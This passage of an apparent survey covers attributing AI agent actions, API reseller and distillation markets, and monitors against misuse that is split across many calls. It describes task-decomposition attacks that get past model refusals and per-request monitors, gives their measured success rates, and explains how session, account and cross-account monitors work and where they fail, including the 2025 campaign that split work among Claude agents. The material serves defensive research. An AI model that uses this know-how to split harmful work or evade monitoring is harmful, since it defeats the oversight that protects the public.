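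Nian and colleagues tested a different checkpoint, a firewall called Aegis, which is unrelated to the system of the same name for scientific supercomputers. It examines each tool call before the call runs, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly interfered with six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to answer.

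Aegis also signs its records and links each one to the previous record by a hash, so later changes are detectable. A company cannot get the same assurance by signing an old log, because someone may have altered it before it was signed. But Aegis identifies only the program that made the call and its session, not the earlier parties in the chain. In the web shop, its record would be strong evidence that the coding agent changed the price file, but might contain nothing about the assistant or the owner.

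The researchers also scanned six open-source agent projects to see how well existing software is prepared for audits. They found 617 possible security problems and rated 269 critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model. These findings are indirect evidence of audit readiness, since a security flaw is not the same as a missing record. Automated scans can also raise many false alarms. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, the researchers' software reported 680 findings and then classified 615 as likely false positives. All three tools in the paper come from the researchers' own group, which has not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a working system.

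### Marks in model output

When a log is missing, an agent's text may still contain evidence of its origin. A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word from several likely candidates, and a watermarking system uses a secret key to favour some candidates slightly. Readers won't normally notice, but someone with the key can test whether the favoured candidates appear more often than chance would explain. Google has marked text from its Gemini app this way since 2024.

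The test needs enough text and enough freedom in word choice. A short answer may not contain a clear signal, and code can be hard to mark because the next symbol is often nearly fixed. Rewriting the text can weaken the mark.

Nian and colleagues adapted the idea to groups of agents. Each agent's text carries a signal tied to its own key, so an auditor can estimate which agent wrote each part of a joint document. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. It also recovered much of the order of the attributed passages, but not the pattern of communication between the agents.

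The method performed much worse in a test that removed all agent identifiers, scoring 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the alternatives. If its scores are the percentage of correct attributions, they are not clearly better than guessing, which would be right about 17% to 25% of the time with four to six agents.

For images and other files, a producer can attach a signed record of origin instead. Otsuka and colleagues describe C2PA, a standard for such records. A C2PA record can identify the model that made a file and list later edits. OpenAI has embedded these records in images from DALL·E 3.

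These methods concern who produced the content, but a provider needs to know who requested it. If company C found its watermark in the shop's code, it would have evidence that its model wrote the code, but every customer of that model could have received text with the same mark. C could use a different mark for each account, but in the web shop example that would identify only the gateway. A mark would be more useful alongside the gateway's logs, which could show which customer received the text.

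### Standards in late 2026

The building blocks for delegation are more developed than the rules for combining them. In an April draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to classify those actors by kind. Another IETF draft, known as AIMS, combines existing standards to identify agents and connect them to their owners. Otsuka and colleagues report that its security considerations section still read "TODO Security" in April.

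Identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan describes a joint session of the OAuth group and WIMSE, a group that works on identities for running programs. Participants discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The answer affects what a service learns when an agent creates a helper, because the two may run the same software but do different tasks under different permissions.

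The same meeting included a session on AUDIT, a proposed working group for tracing delegation and interactions between agents. In the session request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) explains that existing logs and authorization systems each capture part of an agent's behaviour but lack a common way to connect the user's intent, the delegation chain and the resulting actions across organisations. AUDIT would define a shared record format and ways to carry audit information in web requests, and perhaps in OAuth tokens. It would have to fit with work that other groups control on OAuth, WIMSE, Web Bot Auth and remote attestation.

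Those who agree that standards are necessary still disagree about what they should cover. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, from a July session, record strong support for forming a working group on agent protocols. But participants did not support the proposed scope as written and were divided over what the group should produce.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. It covers authentication, authorization, reliable evidence of who did what, prompt injection and governance, but gives no instructions for building a system. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began a separate initiative that month to develop standards that different companies' agents can share. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April that NIST's project and industry guidance both treat the lack of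 a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to business adoption.

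## Finding the customer behind the accounts

When a delegation chain ends at an API key, the provider can identify only the account. It can bill, limit or close that account, which works well as long as each customer has one account and doesn't share it. Resellers, however, may serve thousands of people through one account or spread one customer's requests across thousands of accounts.

### Pooled, rented and automated accounts

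Suppose a customer wants a million answers a day. A single account making that many requests would stand out at once, but a reseller with 20,000 accounts needs only 50 requests a day from each, so none of them looks busy. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, so a daily limit low enough to stop this customer would also stop ordinary programmers. Closing 1,000 of the accounts wouldn't help much either, because the other 19,000 could make up the loss with about 53 requests a day each.

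The best-documented reseller market serves developers in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes "transfer stations", relay services that accept payment in Chinese currency and charge as little as 10% of the official price. Their customers include students, professors, hobbyists and technology companies. The work is almost always divided among people who acquire accounts in bulk, people who run the relay, and people who buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals. If a provider shuts down one relay, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can open within hours.

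According to Qian, some of the supply is discounted or unused quota, and some is subscriptions that several people share. An unknown share comes from accounts bought with stolen card details. The registered account holder may therefore be a dealer, someone who rented out spare capacity, or a made-up person, rather than the person using the model.

The relay also switches accounts automatically. One developer's afternoon of work can be spread across several accounts, and each account's history can mix fragments of work from unrelated developers. A provider that reviews one account at a time may not find any account whose activity looks like that of a single customer.

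### Linking accounts to one another

Providers respond by looking for traits that supposedly separate accounts have in common. Each kind of trait also has innocent explanations.

| Shared trait | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card or billing details | One payer | A company or university pays for its staff |
| IP address or hosting service | One operator or relay | An office network, a VPN or a large cloud company |
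| Timing of requests | One program distributing work | Scheduled jobs that start on the hour |
| Structure of prompts | One customer with one large task | A popular app that puts every user's request in the same template |

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a case with several of these traits. Accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, as if one program were distributing requests among them. Anthropic also gives an example of a repeated prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give complete, transparent reasoning. The prompt is unremarkable by itself, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow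 capability.

A provider could also link accounts by matching the conversations that some coding agents submit. Codex, for example, resends the whole conversation with every request, so if a relay moved a session from one account to another, both accounts would submit the same long opening text. A provider can also plant a marker in the text its own client sends, such as a small variation in the date line, and look for it in traffic from resellers.

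A provider may also group accounts by chaining links. If account 1 shares a card with account 2, and account 2 shares an address with account 3, all three may go in one group. This can uncover a large network, but one busy VPN address could add thousands of unrelated people to the group. Requiring two different kinds of evidence for each link reduces that risk, but the provider will also miss some real members.

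Even when a provider groups accounts correctly, it may identify only the reseller. Anthropic reports that one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Payment and network traits belong mostly to whoever runs the accounts, so the provider has to use the content and timing of requests to tell the customers apart.

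Usage levels offer some further clues. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* to watch for subscriptions with unusually high usage for their price, new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs were probably more reliable before people used agents. An account active all night once suggested that several people shared it, but now it may belong to one person whose agent keeps running while they sleep.

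The agencies also want model providers, cloud companies and API gateways to compare their findings. A customer who splits a job across Anthropic's own API and two cloud companies may look small to each company, and each holds different payment and network records.

### The copying campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence".

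| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that Anthropic traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
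| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%, although DeepSeek is the best known of the three. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and, in some cases, heard from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

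The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each over the whole period. If an exchange is one request and one reply, a programmer with a coding agent could reach that number in a day or two, so a typical account's volume would have revealed little.

That month OpenAI made a similar allegation to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect model outputs.

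Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading members of the Senate Banking Committee. According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* adds that the operators concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning.

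Over 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges come to 640,000 a day, or about 26 per account, roughly half the rate in the example of 20,000 accounts. The accounts active on any one day probably averaged more than that, because some would have been closed or replaced during that time.

The US agencies' advisory followed on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and asserts that distillation is the core of their development strategy. It says they sent requests through the providers' own APIs, cloud companies, gateways that remove identifying data, and transfer stations, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. On the role of the Chinese state, the advisory says only "likely with Chinese government awareness" and does not claim that the state directed the distillation.

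China rejected the accusations. In ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, an embassy spokesperson called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. TechRadar reports that the embassy had answered earlier accusations by saying Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

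Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry did not address the claims about individual companies, the routing of requests or the shared subscriptions. This silence is only weak evidence of guilt, since companies often decline to discuss such accusations.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders cannot inspect the IP addresses, see which metadata pointed to a particular researcher or confirm that an account was fraudulent. There are decent reasons to withhold the records, since they could expose customers and help resellers avoid detection. But readers then have to trust a company with a commercial interest in the result. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some critics saw the February accusations as an attempt to protect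 Anthropic's position through tighter regulation. Others found it hypocritical for an AI developer to object, given how freely developers train on copyrighted work.

Some details in the advisory don't match public facts. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, months after R1 appeared. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, so this may be loose dating rather than a false allegation. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, so using it would not have required an account. These problems don't refute the main claim, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact dates and models.

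The exchange counts are also an uncertain measure of copying. According to the advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development as well as for distillation. The development use would also break Anthropic's regional rules, but an engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug is not necessarily collecting training data. Anthropic has not said how many of the 13 million exchanges were for software development.

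A company can also copy a model without sending it any requests. A transfer station handles every prompt and answer its users exchange with the model, and Qian reports claims by Chinese developers that some operators sell logs of these exchanges. It is unverified whether they do so systematically and who the buyers are. If a lab bought such logs, the provider could trace the requests to thousands of ordinary programmers without finding the lab. Datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear source also circulate on the open web. A Chinese model that writes like Claude could have learned from those, so the resemblance would not show that its maker ran a campaign.

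Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House misread the proxy market by treating it as a tool of a few labs. Much of Qian's evidence comes from informal conversations and public posts, so the details call for some caution. But the central point is plausible, and Anthropic's own description of mixed traffic supports it. An account in a reseller's network may have no part in a lab's campaign, even if the lab is linked to that network.

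### The CISPA audit of resellers

Buyers of resold access have their own attribution problem, because they can't see which model produced the answer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these resale services "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. The researchers, mostly at CISPA, a German information security centre, studied the services between September and December 2025. They started with code from papers at two AI conferences and followed the web addresses in it to other projects. They found 17 services, which had featured in 187 academic papers. Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time of writing.

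The researchers tested only three of the services, which they chose for popularity, public access and range of models. Each offered the same eight models, giving 24 combinations, or endpoints. They sent the same questions to the resellers and the official APIs, and used two methods to check which model was answering. The first, LLMmap, sends selected questions and compares the answers with those of known models. The second is a statistical test of whether the reseller's answers and the official ones could come from the same source.

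LLMmap identified a different model than the one claimed at 11 of the 24 endpoints. At another three it identified the right model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. On six endpoints built with known models, LLMmap was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3% of the time. The statistical test missed about 19% of substitutions.

The evidence is strongest where the fingerprint and the performance agree. Two services sold DeepSeek-Reasoner, which works through a problem before answering, but their answers matched those of the ordinary DeepSeek-Chat. One of the services was 38.89 percentage points less accurate than the official API on a mathematics competition.

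Other matches are less convincing. The model that two services sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 points below GPT-5 in mathematics. A model that small is very unlikely to score so close to GPT-5, so either the fingerprint was wrong or the services used different models at different times. In two other cases, the fingerprint indicated a larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, which a reseller would have little reason to supply deliberately.

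In the audit's best-known result, which concerns Gemini-2.5-flash, the official API scored 83.82% on questions modelled on US medical licensing exams, while the three resellers averaged about 37%. LLMmap identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers, so the buyers may well have received the right model in a damaged form. Qian and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* both present the result as an example of model swapping instead.

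Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers reduced or disabled the model's thinking to save money. That explanation seems incomplete, because GPT-4, which had no separate thinking stage, scored around 80% on similar questions in 2023. A setting that cut answers short might explain more of the collapse. The three services scored within about a point of one another, so they may have shared a supplier or configuration, but the audit cannot establish the cause.

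The audit also tested whether disguised harmful requests got through. The official Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated how easily people could misuse the real model.

Price did not help buyers tell good endpoints from bad ones, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Partial substitution is even harder to notice. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes gateways that replace the model for all requests from those that replace it for only some, and offers a method for estimating the share replaced. If a reseller sends a random 10% of requests to a cheaper model, a buyer who sends 24 test questions, the minimum that Zhang and colleagues recommend, has about an 8% chance (0.9²⁴) of never reaching the substitute. If the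 reseller replaces only 2%, the chance rises to 62%.

A reseller can therefore keep the provider from learning who the user is, and keep the user from learning which model is answering. If the gateway in the web shop worked this way, company A would not know whether company C's model had written the repair. If the repair turned out to be harmful, A might blame C for code that another company's model wrote. C could search its own records for the text, but A would have to trust C to report the result truthfully.

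### Checking people and businesses

The most direct remedy is to ask customers who they are. Anthropic has long required a phone number and payment details. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie, either because of what they were doing or because its systems had flagged the account. Requiring a phone number or card makes each new account more expensive. A photo ID also lets the provider recognise the same person in a second account and refuse them after a ban.

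An identity check establishes who was present when the account passed it, but the user may be someone else. Qian reports that suppliers get past identity checks by using AI-generated documents or by recruiting people in lower-income countries to complete the checks. Qian bases this on informal conversations and desk research, so the scale is unknown. In an earlier case, verified identities from Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to show that they are human, sold for less than $30.

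If stand-ins for Claude accounts cost that much, supplying one for each of the 25,000 accounts in the alleged Alibaba campaign would have cost up to $750,000, or less than 3 cents per exchange. That could ruin a small reseller, but a large AI company could easily afford it. The recruited people may suffer more, since criminals can reuse their faces and documents to open fraudulent financial accounts in their names.

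Selective checks also miss people who never trigger them. Qian acknowledges using Claude from mainland China without being asked for identification. Checking everyone would close that gap, but it would burden millions of honest users and give the provider a large collection of sensitive documents to protect.

Business checks establish who owns and controls a company. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to any business in which companies based in unsupported regions hold a majority stake, even an indirect one, wherever the business operates. This excludes foreign subsidiaries that would pass a check on location alone, but not resellers with acceptable owners, because the check covers only the direct customer and not the people that customer serves. The rule is largely Anthropic's own. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model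 through an API does not count as exporting it, so existing export law gives providers limited support.

A verified-access tier reserves certain capabilities, limits or prices for customers who pass a stricter check. It lets a provider concentrate its effort on the accounts that could do the most harm, and give professionals a sensitive capability they need without opening it to everyone. But the benefits also give people a reason to fake these accounts. Anthropic found that people most often exploited education accounts, security research programmes and startup programmes to set up fraudulent accounts, and it tightened verification for all three. Tiers also do little against distillation, because the ordinary answers every customer receives are useful training data.

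None of these checks identifies an outer agent. The web shop's owner could show a passport, pass a live selfie check and then let company A's assistant run the account.

### Who is shut out

Location rules and identity checks exclude many people who have no interest in copying a model. OpenAI's API, for example, is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran. Most researchers whose papers were in the CISPA audit worked at institutions in regions with restricted access, and peer-reviewed venues accepted 116 of the 187 papers. Zhang and colleagues decline to treat using a reseller as misconduct in itself. They object to researchers attributing results to a named model without being able to show that it produced them.

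Chinese users often complain that Anthropic suspended them without warning, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED report. An Anthropic spokesperson told WIRED that the company uses several detection systems, including identity verification, and works to disrupt proxy networks. Photo checks are a further barrier for people who lack an accepted document or have good reason not to give a foreign company a photo of their face.

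Some of this demand could move to channels where providers know more about the customer. Zhang and colleagues propose academic prices, sponsored research access, and joint projects in which a co-author in a supported region runs the queries. They also suggest that providers offer a small service that checks whether an endpoint really serves their model. For work that doesn't need the strongest models, researchers can run an open model themselves and know which one they used.

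## Detecting violations spread over many calls and models

A provider can know which customer is behind an account without knowing whether that customer is breaking a rule. Most automated checks judge whether a single request or conversation is harmful. Task splitting weakens these checks by dividing a job among separate calls, accounts or models, so that no single recipient sees the whole.

Outer agents constantly split work, usually for innocent reasons. In the web shop, company A's assistant might start several sessions of the coding agent to repair a checkout page. One lists the software on the server, another reads the payment code, and a third checks which accounts can change files. All of these steps help with the repair, but most would also be useful to an intruder.

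### Requests that look harmless

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the hard case. Each part of the harmful job is a request that innocent customers also make, and the harm arises only when someone combines the answers. A better classifier of single requests doesn't solve this, because each request contains nothing wrong. Answering one may supply a piece of a harmful job, but refusing it penalises innocent customers.

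A model's own refusals weaken in the same way. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two prohibited tasks that an expert had already divided into parts. They counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when all the parts arrived in one prompt, 26% when they arrived one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. Two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

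The effect can be larger for models that refuse reliably. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) collected 50 multiple-choice biology questions that were too hard for weak models and that well-guarded models usually refused. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly. A weak model did little better than guessing on its own, but got about half right when it consulted GPT-5 on innocent-looking parts of the questions.

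### What each level of monitoring can see

A provider can recover some of the missing context by looking at more than one request, but looking at more requests costs more and requires keeping more data.

| Level | What the monitor sees | Main cost | What someone must retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One prompt and its answer | One quick check per request | Nothing after the check |
| Session | The conversation so far, including tool results | Repeated reading of a growing text | The session while it lasts |
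| Account | All sessions under one credential | A check per session and a record per customer | Weeks or months of history, or a summary |
| Linked accounts | Related sessions from many customers | A search for every request, and close reading of a few | A searchable store that covers everyone |
| Several providers | Parts of a job that went to different companies | Staff, common formats and agreements | Records that the companies can match |

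Suppose a session monitor rereads the conversation after every step. In a twenty-step job with steps of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 steps' worth of text, compared with 20 for a monitor that reads each step once. Storage is less of a problem for session monitors. Codex resends the full history with every request, so OpenAI could check a whole Codex session without keeping a copy between requests.

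Detecting violations at the account level or above requires the provider to keep some information after a session ends. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching past requests for ones that serve the same hidden goal, and acknowledges that this means retaining and searching sensitive histories. The paper leaves open how common it is to split a goal across sessions, because only providers have the logs needed to measure it.

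### Monitors that read the whole session

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors. Each time a new request arrives, an inexpensive model rereads the requests so far and judges them as a whole. They tested the monitors on harmful agent tasks divided into innocuous parts that people had checked.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, turned those jobs into full transcripts, including an agent's replies and tool calls, and added other material to bring the total to about 6,200 transcripts. They compared 17 monitor configurations, including the 2025 design, with thresholds chosen so that each flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. They also checked whether the first flag was well timed, meaning that it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that achieved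 the goal.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split jobs flagged at any time | Split jobs flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, judging its action | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging its overall intent | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another model call extracts from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

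Reading the whole conversation therefore catches many jobs that reading only the latest message misses. But even the best configuration flagged only half of the jobs at the right time. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often landing on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. A provider that acts on an early flag stops the customer before there is much evidence of a violation.

Monitors that judged the agent's actions also raised false alarms when the agent immediately refused a harmful request. With most of the models tested, they flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts, even though the agent's own safeguard had worked.

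The choice between judging intent and judging actions matters more when the harmful instruction comes from a document the agent reads. On those transcripts, the monitor that judged overall intent had an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while the one that judged actions had an AUC of 0.985. A provider in a stack often can't tell whether an instruction came from a customer, an outer agent or a hostile comment, so a monitor that works for all three sources is more useful. But one model, Gemma 4, wrote the agents' replies in every transcript, and real sessions may be harder to judge.

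In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that avoids rereading earlier messages. It is a small classifier that examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each word or part of a word, instead of text. It keeps a running summary, so each score reflects earlier messages in the session as well as the current one.

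The researchers, from the AI company Reflection AI, trained the monitor on more than a million labelled passages from agents' sessions. They set it to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a large model that read the text. Running the monitor on an extra graphics processor reduced the system's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

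Checking every session this closely is therefore practical for the company that runs the model, but a gateway or harness maker usually has no access to the activations. The monitor also keeps no information between sessions, so it cannot connect the three sessions in the web shop.

### Adding up one customer's sessions

The 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues also tested monitors that take a user's earlier prompts into account. Llama Guard 3, a small guardrail model, had an AUC of 0.60 when judging the parts of split questions separately. Training it on examples of the same kind of splitting raised this to 0.76. The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. This raised a larger model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, but the small model reached only 0.79.

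Classifiers with those scores still make many mistakes. When harmful users' histories also contained many ordinary requests, the share of flags that were correct fell for every classifier the researchers tried.

Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, records which components of prohibited capabilities each customer has obtained. Experts first list the components each capability requires. After each session, a model reads the AI's outputs and marks the components they supplied. Magnet adds these to the customer's list and never removes them. It flags the customer when the list contains a chosen share of any one capability's components. If that share is 60% and a capability has five components, the third one triggers a flag.

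In a balanced test with 336 simulated histories, checking each session separately caught 44.6% of the harmful ones. A monitor that kept the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72%, and Magnet caught 75%. The published percentages fit 168 harmful and 168 harmless histories. If those counts are right, Magnet caught only five more harmful histories than the 20-message monitor, and it wrongly flagged six harmless ones, compared with three for separate checks. Magnet's improvement over separate checks is well worth three more false alarms when half the histories are harmful, but perhaps not in a service where very few are.

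Experts have to write Magnet's lists in advance, so it can't detect a harmful job that nobody has thought of. Magnet also needs one identifier for each person, which a stack often removes. Company C has only the gateway's account, which many strangers may share. A running list of the components obtained through that account would eventually include every component of something prohibited, even if no individual had obtained more than one. The gateway could prevent this by forwarding a stable identifier for each end user, or by running a monitor like Magnet itself.

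### Searching across accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to detect jobs whose parts arrive through different accounts. They first built a test system that divides security exercises among separate sessions. An ordinary monitor caught this system only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier methods.

Their defence works in stages:

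1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a group with similar requests from any account.
3. If the request is suspicious, or if its group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious material, another model reads the related requests together.
4. That model decides whether to allow the new request.

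Only a few requests reached the third stage, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay. The benefit depended on the ratio of ordinary to harmful traffic. With ten ordinary conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of harmful jobs and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of ordinary conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar error rate. With a hundred to one, the system caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both with errors in about 1.5% of ordinary conversations.

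One of the test streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 ordinary ones. A false positive rate of 1.47% would interrupt 400 ordinary conversations, more than there were harmful ones. False positives would probably outnumber harmful conversations by even more in a real service, where misuse is rarer.

The benchmark in Azarafrooz's *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) also hides a few harmful pieces among ordinary work. Its 26 harmful scenarios consist of 109 pieces scattered among roughly 1,100 sessions, about 1,000 of which contain nothing harmful.

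Grouping similar requests unexpectedly helped the monitor get better at recognising attempts to evade it as these accumulated. Six testers who could see the monitor's scores spent two months trying to get past it. They found ways to delay detection, which led the researchers to revise the design, but they tended to reuse variations of what had worked before, even after they changed accounts.

### When the provider cannot link the accounts

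A provider can't tell from the similarity of requests whether the same person will receive the answers. Sun and colleagues explain this with two cases. In one, three strangers each ask for a different component and never meet. In the other, one person controls all three accounts and combines the answers elsewhere. The requests, accounts and times can be identical in both cases. Better traffic analysis can't distinguish them, because the difference lies outside the service.

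If the provider wants to stop the second person, it has to block some of the strangers. Sun and colleagues calculate the smallest number of innocent requests it must block. Assume that each person has one attempt, and that the provider can't tell a harmful request for a component from an innocent one. Let *D* be the expected number of innocent requests that the provider has to block in order to stop every harmful job, and let *B* be the number it is willing to block. The lowest success rate it can achieve for harmful jobs is

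1 − *B*/*D*, or zero if *B* is larger than *D*.

For example, the researchers used 91 harmful programming jobs with 365 components in total. If each component is also requested by one innocent customer, the provider can stop every job by blocking one component of each, which blocks 91 of the 365 innocent requests, or 25%. Stopping half the jobs blocks about half as many innocent requests. When the researchers used 11,393 real substitutes for the innocent requests, which were unevenly spread across the components, stopping every job required blocking 17.5% of them.

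The provider does better if innocent customers return through accounts it recognises and harmful requests come from new ones, because it can then treat new accounts more cautiously. In the analysis, this advantage disappears when people can keep trying after a refusal. The researchers also tested ten policies, requiring each to block at most 1% of innocent requests for the same components and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. All ten either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the harmful jobs.

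This is a worst case, since real attackers make mistakes and leave links between their accounts. But it means a provider can't solve the problem with a better monitor alone. Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities reliably, making new ones costly to create, or controlling how people use the answers.

### A job with twenty steps

A provider can be much less likely to detect a harmful job if it sees only some of the steps. Suppose a job has twenty steps, and a monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others. A provider that sees all twenty steps has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of raising at least one flag. A provider that sees only five has a 23% chance.

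False flags on honest customers accumulate in the same way. If the monitor flags each harmless step with a probability of 1%, it has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of raising at least one flag during a harmless twenty-step job, such as the repair the web shop's owner asks for. To reduce that chance to 1%, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one harmless step in 2,000.

A provider could wait for a second flag before acting:

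| Rule | Harmful job, 20 steps visible | Harmful job, 5 steps visible | Harmless job, 20 steps visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 64% | 23% | 18% |
| At least two flags | 26% | 2% | 2% |

The second flag protects honest customers well, but a provider that used it and saw only five steps would miss almost every harmful job, so the rule is useful only to someone who sees most of the work.

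Harmful jobs are also rare. If 1,000 of a million jobs are harmful, the one-flag rule catches about 640 of them but also flags about 182,000 harmless jobs. At ten minutes each, reviewing those false alarms would take about 30,000 hours. The two-flag rule catches about 260 harmful jobs and flags 17,000 harmless ones, so more than 98% of the flagged jobs would still be harmless. Such a flag justifies a closer look, perhaps first by a stronger model and then by a person, but it doesn't justify closing an account.

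All of this assumes that flags are independent, but real steps often share a file name, a writing style or a subject, so their flags are correlated. In the extreme case, the monitor flags either all twenty steps or none, and the chance of catching the harmful job falls from 64% to 5%. Correlation also means that fewer customers doing harmless work trigger alarms, but those who do, such as security testers, trigger them repeatedly, so a second flag adds little evidence.

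The person dividing the job may also choose steps that are less suspicious than average, which would lower the 5%. So a provider can't calculate its error rate for whole jobs from the rate for single steps. It has to measure both on complete jobs, including long and entirely ordinary ones.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case of task splitting involved Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. A program outside Claude tracked the whole operation and divided it into tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, which helped the group get past Claude's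 safeguards for a while.

The individual tasks did not reveal the operation, but Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so large and sustained. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people approving the main decisions.

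Anthropic investigated for ten days, using Claude extensively to analyse the data. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

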